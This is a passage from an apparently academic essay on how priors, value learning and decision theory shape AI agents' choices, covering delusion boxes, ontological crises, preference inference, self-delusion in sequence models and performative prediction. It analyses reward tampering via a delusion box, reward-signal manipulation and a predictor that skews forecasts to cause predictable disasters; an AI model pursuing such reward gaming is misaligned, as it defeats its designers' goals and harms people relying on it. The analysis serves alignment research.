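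Daniel Dewey's alternative is the value learner, an agent that starts out uncertain about its utility function. It assigns probabilities to several candidate functions, updates them from its observations and maximises the probability-weighted average. The designers have to specify what counts as evidence for which utility function. Observations alone cannot correct this specification, because the agent uses it to interpret them. The value learner therefore still depends on a prior that data cannot overrule, in this case a prior about values.

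Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) starts from a thought experiment in which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau give an agent a "delusion box" that can replace its observations with any others. If the box exists, an agent that maximises reward can use it to get a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent would otherwise average 0.8, and let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P), so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 0.83. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it too.

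Bill Hibbard proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then evaluates the hidden states of that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in his mental model of the house.

In his first example, the environment has three bits, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 if they were equal, except that with 1% probability it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v, but it has a delusion box, meaning that it can overwrite what it sees. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches r, "the environment variable that is not observed".

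Once the agent has learned the model, it can work out r from the last s it saw. If it overwrites its observations, it has to extrapolate, and the random changes in s accumulate. After about 70 steps its guesses are right only 72% of the time, and in the long run they are no better than a coin toss. The agent therefore does not overwrite its observations. Hibbard says he shows this by examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. He adds that the agent would have no reason to keep observing a deterministic environment after it had learned the model.

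The example's model also has an observationally equivalent counterpart, which replaces r with its opposite, r′, and adjusts the rules so that s and v behave as before. Both models give every observation the same probability. But an agent that matches its action to r′ is wrong about r at every step and cannot detect this from its observations. Hibbard's agent avoids the second model only because his prior favours short models and the extra negations make this one slightly longer.

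His agent also relies on the prior more heavily than a Bayesian mixture does, because it uses only the most probable model. If it gives the real cure a weight of 0.7, it values the new treatment at 1, as if the cure were certain. It would therefore choose the treatment over an alternative worth 0.8, whereas an agent that averages over both hypotheses would value the treatment at 0.7 and choose the alternative. If the weight falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the value his agent gives the treatment falls from 1 to 0.

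The designers must describe the things they care about before the agent has a model, so the description has to match something in the model the agent later learns. Hibbard accepts that it may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The description may also match several things. Hibbard calls these descriptions prior assumptions about the environment and expects designers to get them right for agents in the physical world. He restates the proposal in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he notes that such a utility function must depend on the agent's entire history, because the model depends on that history.

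### When the world model changes

The matching problem becomes harder when an agent replaces one model with another. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrate this with an agent meant to produce diamond. The designers can define diamond precisely as an arrangement of atoms, but the agent's world models are computer programs, and someone has to specify which parts of such a program count as atoms. A program that simulates quantum physics may have no parts that correspond neatly to atoms. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things and states a model uses to describe the world.

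de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looks at the moment when the agent changes its mind. An agent with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, its utility function no longer has a defined value for the states it now believes in. Its predictions have improved, but it cannot plan until it has translated its goal. De Blanc recognises that a utility function over observations sidesteps the crisis, since the set of possible observations stays the same. He rejects that solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

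His own method works for models with finitely many hidden states. It searches for two translations between new and old states, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. These predictions cover observations and transitions between hidden states, and the mismatch is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences. The agent then assigns each new state the average utility of the old states it translates to.

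De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. The best result of ten searches matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, which agrees with intuition. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is computationally intractable for large models.

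The method cannot assign different utilities to observationally equivalent states, because it judges translations by their predictions. Suppose the medical system's old model has one state that produces the reading "cured", with a utility of 1. Its new model has two such states, one for patients who are healthy and one for patients who only appear healthy, and nothing the system can do or observe distinguishes them. The old state is the best match for both, so both get a utility of 1, and the system values a false cure as highly as a real one. Someone would have to add the information that the old utility function was about health, because comparing predictions cannot supply it.

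### Preferences inferred from behaviour

Designers who cannot write down a utility function may want the system to infer one from human behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this approach faces the same problem even with unlimited data. They assume that the system is given the environment and the person's entire policy, so it can predict every action perfectly.

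Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function has a compatible planner, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless one assumes something about the planner.

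The obvious remedy is a prior that favours simple pairs. But three absurd pairs are also very simple:

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant that maximises this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always outputs the person's behaviour | 0 for every action | Anything, since all actions score the same |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | What the person would have done |
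| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person would have done |

A short program can construct each of these from any compatible pair by applying p to R, which yields π, and then writing down the corresponding row. The shortest program for an absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair, including the right one. The second row also resembles a construction by Dewey, who claims that any agent can be written as a maximiser of utility over its history. In the discussion *Nope. Humans do have utility functions*, a critic objects that the construction merely uses the agent to simulate itself and labels its actions "utility=1".

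A simplicity prior also barely distinguishes a reward function from its opposite. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its opposite. Then the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and takes only slightly longer to describe. For example, someone who usually wins at chess may want to win and play well, or may want to lose and be so confused that each attempt to lose produces a strong move. Asking him doesn't help, because his answers are part of the behaviour that both pairs predict.

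Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the strength of every bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on who is judging, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. If the reasonable pair takes 100 more bits to specify than an absurd one, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰. This claim about complexity is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and the result about opposite rewards does not depend on it.

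An assistant that is wrong about the reward function can perform badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, its regret will be at least half the maximum for some reward function. A system that only predicts or imitates the person avoids this risk because it never needs to separate p from R. The separation matters when the system should do better than the person, or act for him in situations he has never faced.

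Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the result depends on the programming language. In some languages the reasonable pair has the shortest description of all, since a language can encode it as the single symbol 0. But to design such a language, one must already know which pair is reasonable. Their proof covers languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers, have short programs.

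Another reply is that people routinely infer each other's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One such assumption, common in machine learning, is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but make random mistakes. This assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic. Under it, someone who always intends to save money but always spends it would appear to prefer spending. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting from a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit the behaviour of a person with unknown biases. The starting point then serves as the normative assumption.

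Data about the brain might rule out some planners, such as one that ignores all rewards, if nothing in the brain works that way. But someone would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting and which as error. In response to this difficulty, the *Value Learning* sequence on the Alignment Forum re-examines the arguments for giving an AI a utility function.

### How far choices determine a prior

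The ambiguity extends to probabilities. Expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. Multiplying a state's probability by a positive factor and dividing all utilities in that state by the same factor therefore leaves every expected utility unchanged. The factor can differ between states, but the new probabilities must add up to 1.

Take the version of the medical system that gives both hypotheses a probability of 0.5, and use factors of 1.6 and 0.4:

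| | Cure is real | Cure is false | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| New treatment | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Old treatment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Changed probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| New treatment | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Old treatment | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

No choice between actions can show whether the system assigns a probability of 0.5 or 0.8 to the new treatment being a real cure. A system that assigns 0.8 will make the same choices as one that assigns 0.5 if it values the old treatment four times as highly in a world where the new one doesn't work.

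In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that preferences which satisfy certain axioms determine a unique probability distribution. He ruled out the exchange between probability and utility by assuming that utility is state-independent, meaning that a consequence has the same utility in every state. The old treatment has a utility of 0.6 in both states under the original description, but 0.375 in one and 1.5 in the other under the changed description, so the assumption allows only the original. In general, if the difference in utility between two consequences must be the same in all states both before and after the change, the factor that multiplies the probabilities must also be the same in all states. It must then be 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 in both descriptions.

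The assumption makes the probabilities unique, but the agent's choices fit the changed description equally well. Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* shows how the assumption can fail in an ordinary case. Suppose we measure someone's probability of hyperinflation by offering him bets in dollars. If he thinks hyperinflation has a probability of 20% and would make a dollar worth a hundredth as much, he will be indifferent between a bet that pays one dollar if there is no hyperinflation and a bet that pays 400 dollars if there is. Anyone who ignores the change in the value of money will conclude that he gives hyperinflation a probability of about 0.25%.

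David Matolcsi's remedy is to bet on something whose value does not depend on the event, such as the appearance of a happy planet far away. He finds that this works for questions about rain or inflation but fails for some more abstract ones. For example, if the question is how many alien civilisations exist, another happy planet may be worth less in a universe that already has many. In such cases he prefers to ask which action somebody has to choose, without first assigning a probability.

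One can also try to describe consequences so fully that their utility cannot depend on anything else. In *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, Schwarz considers Savage's separation of states from consequences fairly harmless as long as the consequences include everything an agent may care about. In the medical example, the consequence would then be "the patient is really cured", which has utility 1 in every state. But Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including an action that really cures the patient with the new treatment in a world where the treatment doesn't work.

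The theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoids such impossible actions. It assigns both probability and desirability to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each is given that one of them is true. *A note on the scaling of desirability* (Schwarz) points out that desirabilities therefore depend on probabilities. If you prefer A to B and learn that A is more likely than B, "A or B" becomes more attractive. Bolker's 1998 notes for a symposium on *The Logic of Decision* give the corresponding condition on preferences, which is that "A or B" ranks between A and B whenever one is preferred to the other.

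In this theory, preferences leave some freedom in the probabilities, but less than in the table. The factor for a proposition must have the form c · Des + d, where Des is the proposition's desirability and c and d are the same for all propositions. Two equally desirable possible worlds therefore keep their relative probabilities. A real cure and a false one are not equally desirable, so their odds can change. For example, a system that gives the real cure a probability of 0.5 after the new treatment, and values the old treatment at 0.6, can have the same preferences as one with a probability of 0.8 and a value of 0.857. Both prefer the old treatment, the first by 0.6 to 0.5 and the second by 0.857 to 0.8.

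Abram Demski's post *Probability is real and value is complex* represents each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its desirability. The agent prefers steeper arrows. Rotating all the arrows together by a small enough angle changes the probabilities but not the agent's preferences. Demski thinks this models the subjective side of probability better than the older theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which takes the probabilities as given.

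The factor c · Des + d must be positive for every proposition. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, c must be 0, which makes the probabilities unique. A bounded utility function, the simplest protection against Pascal's mugging, therefore removes one way of making the probabilities unique. Another way is to stop deriving beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce (1999), in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, proves a Bolker-style theorem that takes both probability and preference as basic.

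### Priors as degrees of caring

If preferences do not fully determine the probabilities, a prior may be partly a statement of values. Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four interpretations of the weights on possible worlds. They could be beliefs about which world is the only real one or, if all possible worlds are real, beliefs about which one we are in. They could also measure how real each world is. Finally, if all possible worlds are real, the weights could express how much we care about each.

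Dai finds all four readings arbitrary. A prior should represent complete ignorance, but any particular prior contains information. For example, a universal prior contains information about which reference machine its author used, and nothing explains where that information came from. Evolution may have given us useful expectations, but the same question then applies to evolution's prior. Dai leans towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

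The philosopher Hilary Greaves had proposed a similar idea for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, she argues that an agent who knows this is not uncertain about which result will occur. The probabilities in a decision theorem can instead express how much the agent cares about each future branch.

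A commenter on Dai's post raises the worry of wishful thinking, asking why anyone should then use a simplicity prior when a prior under which everything turns out well would be more pleasant. Dai replies that people can't choose what to care about in this way, just as they don't give every outcome infinite utility in order to be satisfied. He then asks whether the commenter, given a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets because they win in some worlds. If not, Dai argues, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point, but added that in his own experience wishing for things had never worked.

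Another worry is that if probabilities express how much people care about different futures, nobody could be wrong. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* accepts that giving heads a probability of 90% means caring nine times as much about the futures with heads as about those with tails, but denies that differing beliefs can therefore never be mistaken. Dai's account also allows people to make errors when they work out what their weights imply, and he explains wishful thinking as one such error. A commenter on *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* asks whether a person who cares only about universes with a God thereby believes in God with probability 1. It is hard to see how someone who interprets all probabilities as caring could answer no. That seems a good reason to limit the interpretation to the part of a prior that evidence cannot affect.

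In the medical example, the two readings have the same practical implications for a designer. The choice between weights of 0.7 and 0.5 determines which treatment patients get, and no data will ever show that the choice was wrong. The designer therefore has to justify the weights as they would a value judgment, by considering who would be harmed by each mistake.

### Holding a system to its predictions

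A commenter on Dai's post mentions scoring rules, which suggest a reply to the problem that changes in probability can be offset by changes in utility. Suppose the system also has to announce probabilities, and its trainers score them by log loss. If a state occurs half the time, announcing 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.693 nats per trial, while announcing 0.8 gives 0.916, a difference of about 22 nats over 100 trials. Two descriptions that fit the same choices therefore imply different announcements, and the data support one over the other.

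This works because the trainers count a nat of loss equally in every state. If a nat in the first state counted four times as much as a nat in the second, a system with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would minimise its expected loss by announcing 0.8 and 0.2. Training by log loss therefore gives the score the state-independence that Savage had to assume. The trained probabilities also apply to choices, provided the system uses the same ones when it acts.

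Log loss can only score a prediction once somebody has seen the outcome. In the medical example, weights of 0.7 and 0.5 on the real cure give the same probability to every reading of the display, so they always receive the same score. The trainers could ask the system how probable it is that a patient is really cured. If they have an instrument that the system lacks, they can score its answer and teach it something about health. If they don't, they can only compare its answer with their own opinion, which the system will learn to reproduce. The only other evidence is the system's choices, which reveal only the product of weight and utility. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a real cure worth 1.4 leads to the same treatment as a weight of 0.7 on a cure worth 1.

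## When the system's own output changes what happens next

A system that learns from records of someone else's actions can choose badly even if it observes every outcome that matters to it. The person in the records may have known things that the system does not, in which case his actions reveal something about the world that the same actions don't reveal when the system takes them.

### Observing an action and taking one

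A prize is behind either the left-hand or the right-hand door, with equal probability. An expert knows where it is and always opens the correct door. A predictor trained on records of his choices learns that he opens each door half the time and always finds the prize. Its expected log loss is 0.69 nats on which door he opens and zero on what he finds, which is the lowest possible without the expert's knowledge.

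Now the predictor has to act in the expert's place. It samples an action from its own predictions and gets "left". In the records, the prize was on the left whenever the expert opened the left door, so the predictor becomes certain that the prize is there, although the chance is only one half. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this example with two boxes, one of which contains a frog. If the prize is worth +1 and the frog −1, opening a box at random has an expected utility of 0. The predictor expects +1, so it would turn down a guaranteed 0.9 and open a box instead.

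The predictor has confused two probabilities. The observational probability P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that one has observed action a. The interventional probability P(o | do(a)) is the probability of o if the system itself sets the action to a, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. If θ is the location of the prize, then

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ),

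where both sums run over θ. The formulas differ only in the weights on θ. The expert's action moves all the weight to one location, while the system's own action leaves the weights at one half each. Predicting the records takes only the first formula. Choosing an action takes the second, at least on the causal view of choice, which has a serious rival.

The predictor's distribution over the records is exact, but its distribution over the results of its own action differs from the true one by a total variation distance of 0.5. Since the utility range is 2, the error in expected utility can be at most 1, and the predictor's error equals this maximum.

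### Delusions in sequence models

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. It can arise in any sequence model (a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the items before it) when someone uses the model to imitate people who knew something hidden. In the story of the boxes, opening one corrects the error, but over many rounds the error can sustain itself.

In their demonstration, an imperfect expert plays a bandit with five arms. He knows which arm is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and he chooses each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A model of the expert then plays 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best. Each time it pulls an arm, it multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, against any one of the others, by the following factor:

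| How the model treats its own choice | After a reward | After no reward |
|---|---|---|
| As an observation | 18 | 2 |
| As an intervention | 3 | 1/3 |

The result of a pull multiplies the model's odds that the chosen arm is best by 3 if the arm pays and by 1/3 if it doesn't. Treating the choice as an observation multiplies the odds by another 6, because the expert chooses the best arm six times as often as any other. The odds therefore double every time the arm fails to pay. In Ortega and colleagues' three sample runs of this model, it settled on the best arm in one and mostly played a worse arm in the other two. In the three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it was playing the best arm nearly every time by the end.

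The remedy is to leave the probability of the system's own action out of Bayes' rule, so that the new weight of θ is proportional to

w(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The system then learns from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. If it chooses each action by drawing a θ from these weights and doing what the expert would do under that θ, it is using Thompson sampling.

This remedy requires causal knowledge. If opening the left door made the prize appear behind it, the predictor's certainty would be justified, and the expert's records would look the same. Predicting the records does not require distinguishing the two causal explanations, so before the system first acts, only its prior can favour one over the other.

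Training can also teach a system to treat its actions correctly. In a procedure that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the system predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction and continues from there. The expert then reveals what he would have done, and the system is scored by log loss on the probability it gave that action. The procedure needs an expert who can respond to the system's mistakes, and no number of recordings can replace him. Once the system departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would follow, and another recording that begins with the system's action may come from a task where the prize was elsewhere. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

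They give the same warning about asking a model for the actions that precede a good result. For example, a bet might pay 1 on one day in ten and nothing on other days, while a safe option always pays 0.5. In every record that ends with a payment of 1, the person took the bet. A system that imitates those records will bet too, and earn 0.1 on average instead of 0.5.

A language model predicts from text that includes its own earlier words. If it guesses and then treats the guess as if an informed person had written it, it counts the guess as evidence that the guess is true. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to a menu item that the customer has already corrected. They argue from how prediction works and report no measurements on a real language model. They expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals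 most of what the people in it know, and large when the conversation is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more. They add that later training a model on its own output would only confirm its biases.

### Two forms of prior

AIXI avoids this delusion because its prior is action-conditional, meaning that its hypotheses take actions as inputs and assign no probabilities to them. The agent's choice of action therefore doesn't change the hypotheses' weights; only the resulting observation and reward can.

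A joint prior covers the whole history, including the agent's actions. Each hypothesis describes the agent together with its surroundings, and the agent's own action shifts the weights on the hypotheses just as an observation does. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies how an agent could choose with such a model. It assumes a hidden state s that may influence both the agent's actions and its observations. A causal agent treats its action a as an intervention and evaluates it with the weights P(s). An evidential agent treats the action as evidence about the state, so it uses P(s | a).

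Evidential and causal agents disagree in Newcomb's problem. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent also to take a transparent box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential agent values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. The causal agent takes both, reasoning that its choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and that taking both yields $1,000 more whatever that box contains.

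The evidential view has a good case here, since agents that take one box usually end up rich. With these sums, taking one box has the higher evidential value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues point to everyday cases, such as employers who predict whether an employee is trustworthy, and note that someone who predicts an AI's behaviour may have its source code.

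An evidential agent can also reject the delusion about the doors, because it chooses without the expert's information. If its hypotheses correctly describe how it chooses, then its choice of "left" is equally probable wherever the prize is, so the choice cancels out of Bayes' rule. On either view, the predictor was wrong to apply the expert's statistics to itself.

The toxoplasmosis problem favours the causal agent. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. The agent would enjoy petting a kitten, and petting does not cause infection, but infected people pet kittens more often. The evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten because petting would be evidence that it is infected. An evidentialist might reply that an agent already aware of its fondness for cats learns nothing more from petting one, but this reply does not help an agent that cannot observe its own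 inclinations.

When an agent acts repeatedly, the evidential view splits into two, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. In a longer version of the story, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that updates on its next action pays the doctor. An agent that updates on its whole policy skips the doctor, because it would refuse to pet a kitten and infers from this that it is probably healthy. The causal view has only one version, and its agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box first, both evidential agents avoid looking, because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its agents obtain, and conclude that neither the evidential nor the causal theory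 is the final answer.

The causal agent's choices also depend on a part of its prior that cannot be determined from data. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state to the environment's randomness without changing the probability of any history. This can change what the causal agent chooses, but not what the evidential agents choose. How to divide the uncertainty between the two was an open question in 2015.

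### Agents among similar agents

Universal priors run into a problem when agents reason about one another. The convergence theorems apply only if each agent's prior gives some weight to the truth about the others, a condition called the grain of truth. Two AIXI agents that meet fail this condition because AIXI's hypothesis class leaves out AIXI itself, so neither agent gives any weight to the environment it is in. Adding the missing policy to the class does not solve this in general, because the larger class changes one agent's best policy, the other agent's class must then include the new policy, and so on.

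Earlier work solved the problem for action-conditional agents with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about the outputs of programs that may consult the same device. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the solution to agents with a joint prior. Such an agent's hypotheses are "universes" that contain both the agent and its environment, so it predicts its own actions along with its observations. It chooses by the evidential rule, with only its next action as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this rule partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also point out that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions.

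Agents can cooperate when they treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets a utility of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A causal agent treats the probability that the other player cooperates as fixed, so defecting has higher expected utility whatever that probability is. An evidential agent that expects the other player to make the same choice with probability q values cooperating at 3q and defecting at 5 − 4q, so it cooperates if q exceeds 5/7. If two evidential agents are exact copies, q is 1 and they get 3 each, while two causal agents would get 1 each.

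A simplicity prior supports this kind of reasoning because a universe with two copies of one program takes fewer bits to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a universal prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, and that when the grain of truth condition holds, the agents' predictions about themselves and each other converge to the truth. A joint agent of this kind would eventually learn that its own choice of door gives it no information about the prize.

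The agents' behaviour then approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to that agent's beliefs. Those beliefs may be false about actions the agent does not take, and the agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions. Dropping the grain of truth causes other failures. Meulemans and colleagues cite work by Wyeth and Hutter on "joint AIXI", an agent with a joint universal prior but no reflective oracle. Its own behaviour lies outside its hypothesis class, and it fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations that no program can generate.

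A joint prior has to give every action some probability, because the probability of an outcome conditional on a zero-probability action is undefined. If the action's probability is tiny, the conditional probability is defined but can be misleading. For example, an agent may be deciding whether to switch off its own brakes. Under an ordinary hypothesis with weight 0.999, the agent does this one time in a million and then crashes. Under a strange hypothesis with weight 0.001, it does this half the time and all goes well. Conditional on switching off the brakes, the strange hypothesis has a weight of 0.998, so an evidential agent expects almost no risk. With an action-conditional prior, that weight would have stayed at 0.001. The agent's predictive record would not reveal the problem, because the agent has hardly ever switched off its brakes.

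Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. This helps an agent playing against a copy of itself, because its own action is reliable evidence of what the copy will do. In the brakes example, the agent would choose an action because it is evidence for a pleasant hypothesis, and would then crash.

### What robustness to change requires

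Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent needs causal knowledge, however much data it has about correlations, to keep choosing well when its environment changes in many different ways.

In their setting, the agent observes some variables of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility. The changes are local interventions. Each one fixes a variable, or transforms its values by a rule that ignores all other variables. Mixtures that apply one of several interventions at random also count. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no chance to retrain. If one knows its optimal policy for every such mixture, one can reconstruct the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility, including variables it cannot observe. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

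- The decision does not affect the variables through which the environment influences utility. This fits classification but excludes most planning problems.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities of the environment, so that some changes call for a different policy.
- The environment is not a finely tuned exception. For example, a variable might affect only how widely utility varies and never its average, and then no choice would reveal it. Such cases have measure zero among all possible parameter values.

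The proof infers probabilities from the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose the agent can bet on an event Y, gaining 1 if Y happens and losing 1 if it does not. To find the probability p of Y when another variable X is set to 1, we set X to 1 with probability q and otherwise prevent Y. The bet is then worth 2pq − 1 on average, so an optimal agent starts betting when q reaches 1/(2p). If it switches at q = 0.625, p is 0.8. Repeating this with X set to 0 shows whether X affects the probability of Y. An agent that gets all these choices right must in effect know these probabilities.

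Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider policies whose regret, the shortfall from the best expected utility, is at most δ. From such policies one can reconstruct an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with small regret after any such change, and for any utility function of the modelled variables, including those the agent was not trained on.

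Here, "must have learned" means that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, not necessarily that the agent has a separate component representing one. The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. Records of two correlated variables X and Y may fit "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally well, in which case even a perfect predictor of the records cannot tell which is true without interventions or further assumptions about the causes. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that robustness to every local intervention is a strong requirement, and expect less robust agents to reveal only part of the causal structure. They also expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result, discussed in a later section.

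### Predictions that bring about what they predict

Even a system that only publishes predictions influences the world if people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, if a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default, it charges them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let f(p) be the probability of an event once the system has published p as its probability. The prediction is self-confirming if f(p) = p. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. If the published number is at least 0.5, many customers withdraw their money and the probability of a run is 0.9. If it is lower, the probability of a run is 0.1. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both self-confirming, and both are perfectly accurate. If a run costs customers 100 million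 dollars, the expected cost is 10 million dollars with the first prediction and 90 million with the second.

The two predictions have the same expected log loss, 0.325 nats, because an event with probability 0.9 is as easy to predict as one with probability 0.1. The data don't show which prediction is better either. After the newspaper has published 0.9 for many similar banks, about 90% of them will have had runs, and any other number would score worse on those data. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it brings about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that such data cannot refute the claim that the predictor is optimal. Finding out whether another prediction would have been better requires a comparison with the data that would have resulted from publishing it, which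 *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls a counterfactual comparison.

The outcome may then depend on where the system starts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smoother version of the bank run:

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-confirming predictions here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper publishes 0.5, the probability of a run is 0.476. If it then publishes 0.476, the probability falls again, and repeated retraining leads to 0.1. If it starts by publishing 0.7, the probability rises to 0.718 and then towards 0.9. Two predictors with different priors can therefore move further apart as data accumulate, with each becoming accurate because its predictions affect whether a run happens.

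A system could also minimise log loss while taking its own influence into account. In the smooth example, it would do best by publishing about 0.973, which would make the probability of a run about 0.937. The expected log loss would be 0.252 nats, lower than at any self-confirming prediction. The system would overstate the risk and usually cause a run, because near-certain disasters are easy to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions the score-maximising prediction is almost never self-confirming. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and a quadratic scoring rule, the average distance between the best-scoring prediction and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

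Changing the scoring rule solves only part of this problem. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring prediction as close as desired to the probability that results from it, provided there is a known limit on how strongly that probability reacts to the prediction. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, and the system may still prefer one self-confirming prediction over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring prediction arbitrarily close to the resulting probabilities.

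Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable predictor if people react only weakly to predictions and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. They also show that stable predictors are then close to those with the lowest loss, counting the effect of the predictions themselves. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case with stronger reactions in which methods for finding stable predictors converge to the predictor with the highest loss.

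Unlike minimising loss with influence included, retraining treats the latest outcome probabilities as fixed at each step, so the system has no incentive to steer people towards predictable outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could make predictive systems safer. However, the starting point still determines whether retraining leads to 0.1 or 0.9, so whoever sets the newspaper's first prediction should consider the harm a bank run would do.

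## Rare errors at costly moments: is the universal prior malign?

The convergence bound limits a predictor's total loss, but not when that loss occurs. Someone who only scores forecasts can ignore the timing, but it matters when a city's safety depends on one particular forecast.

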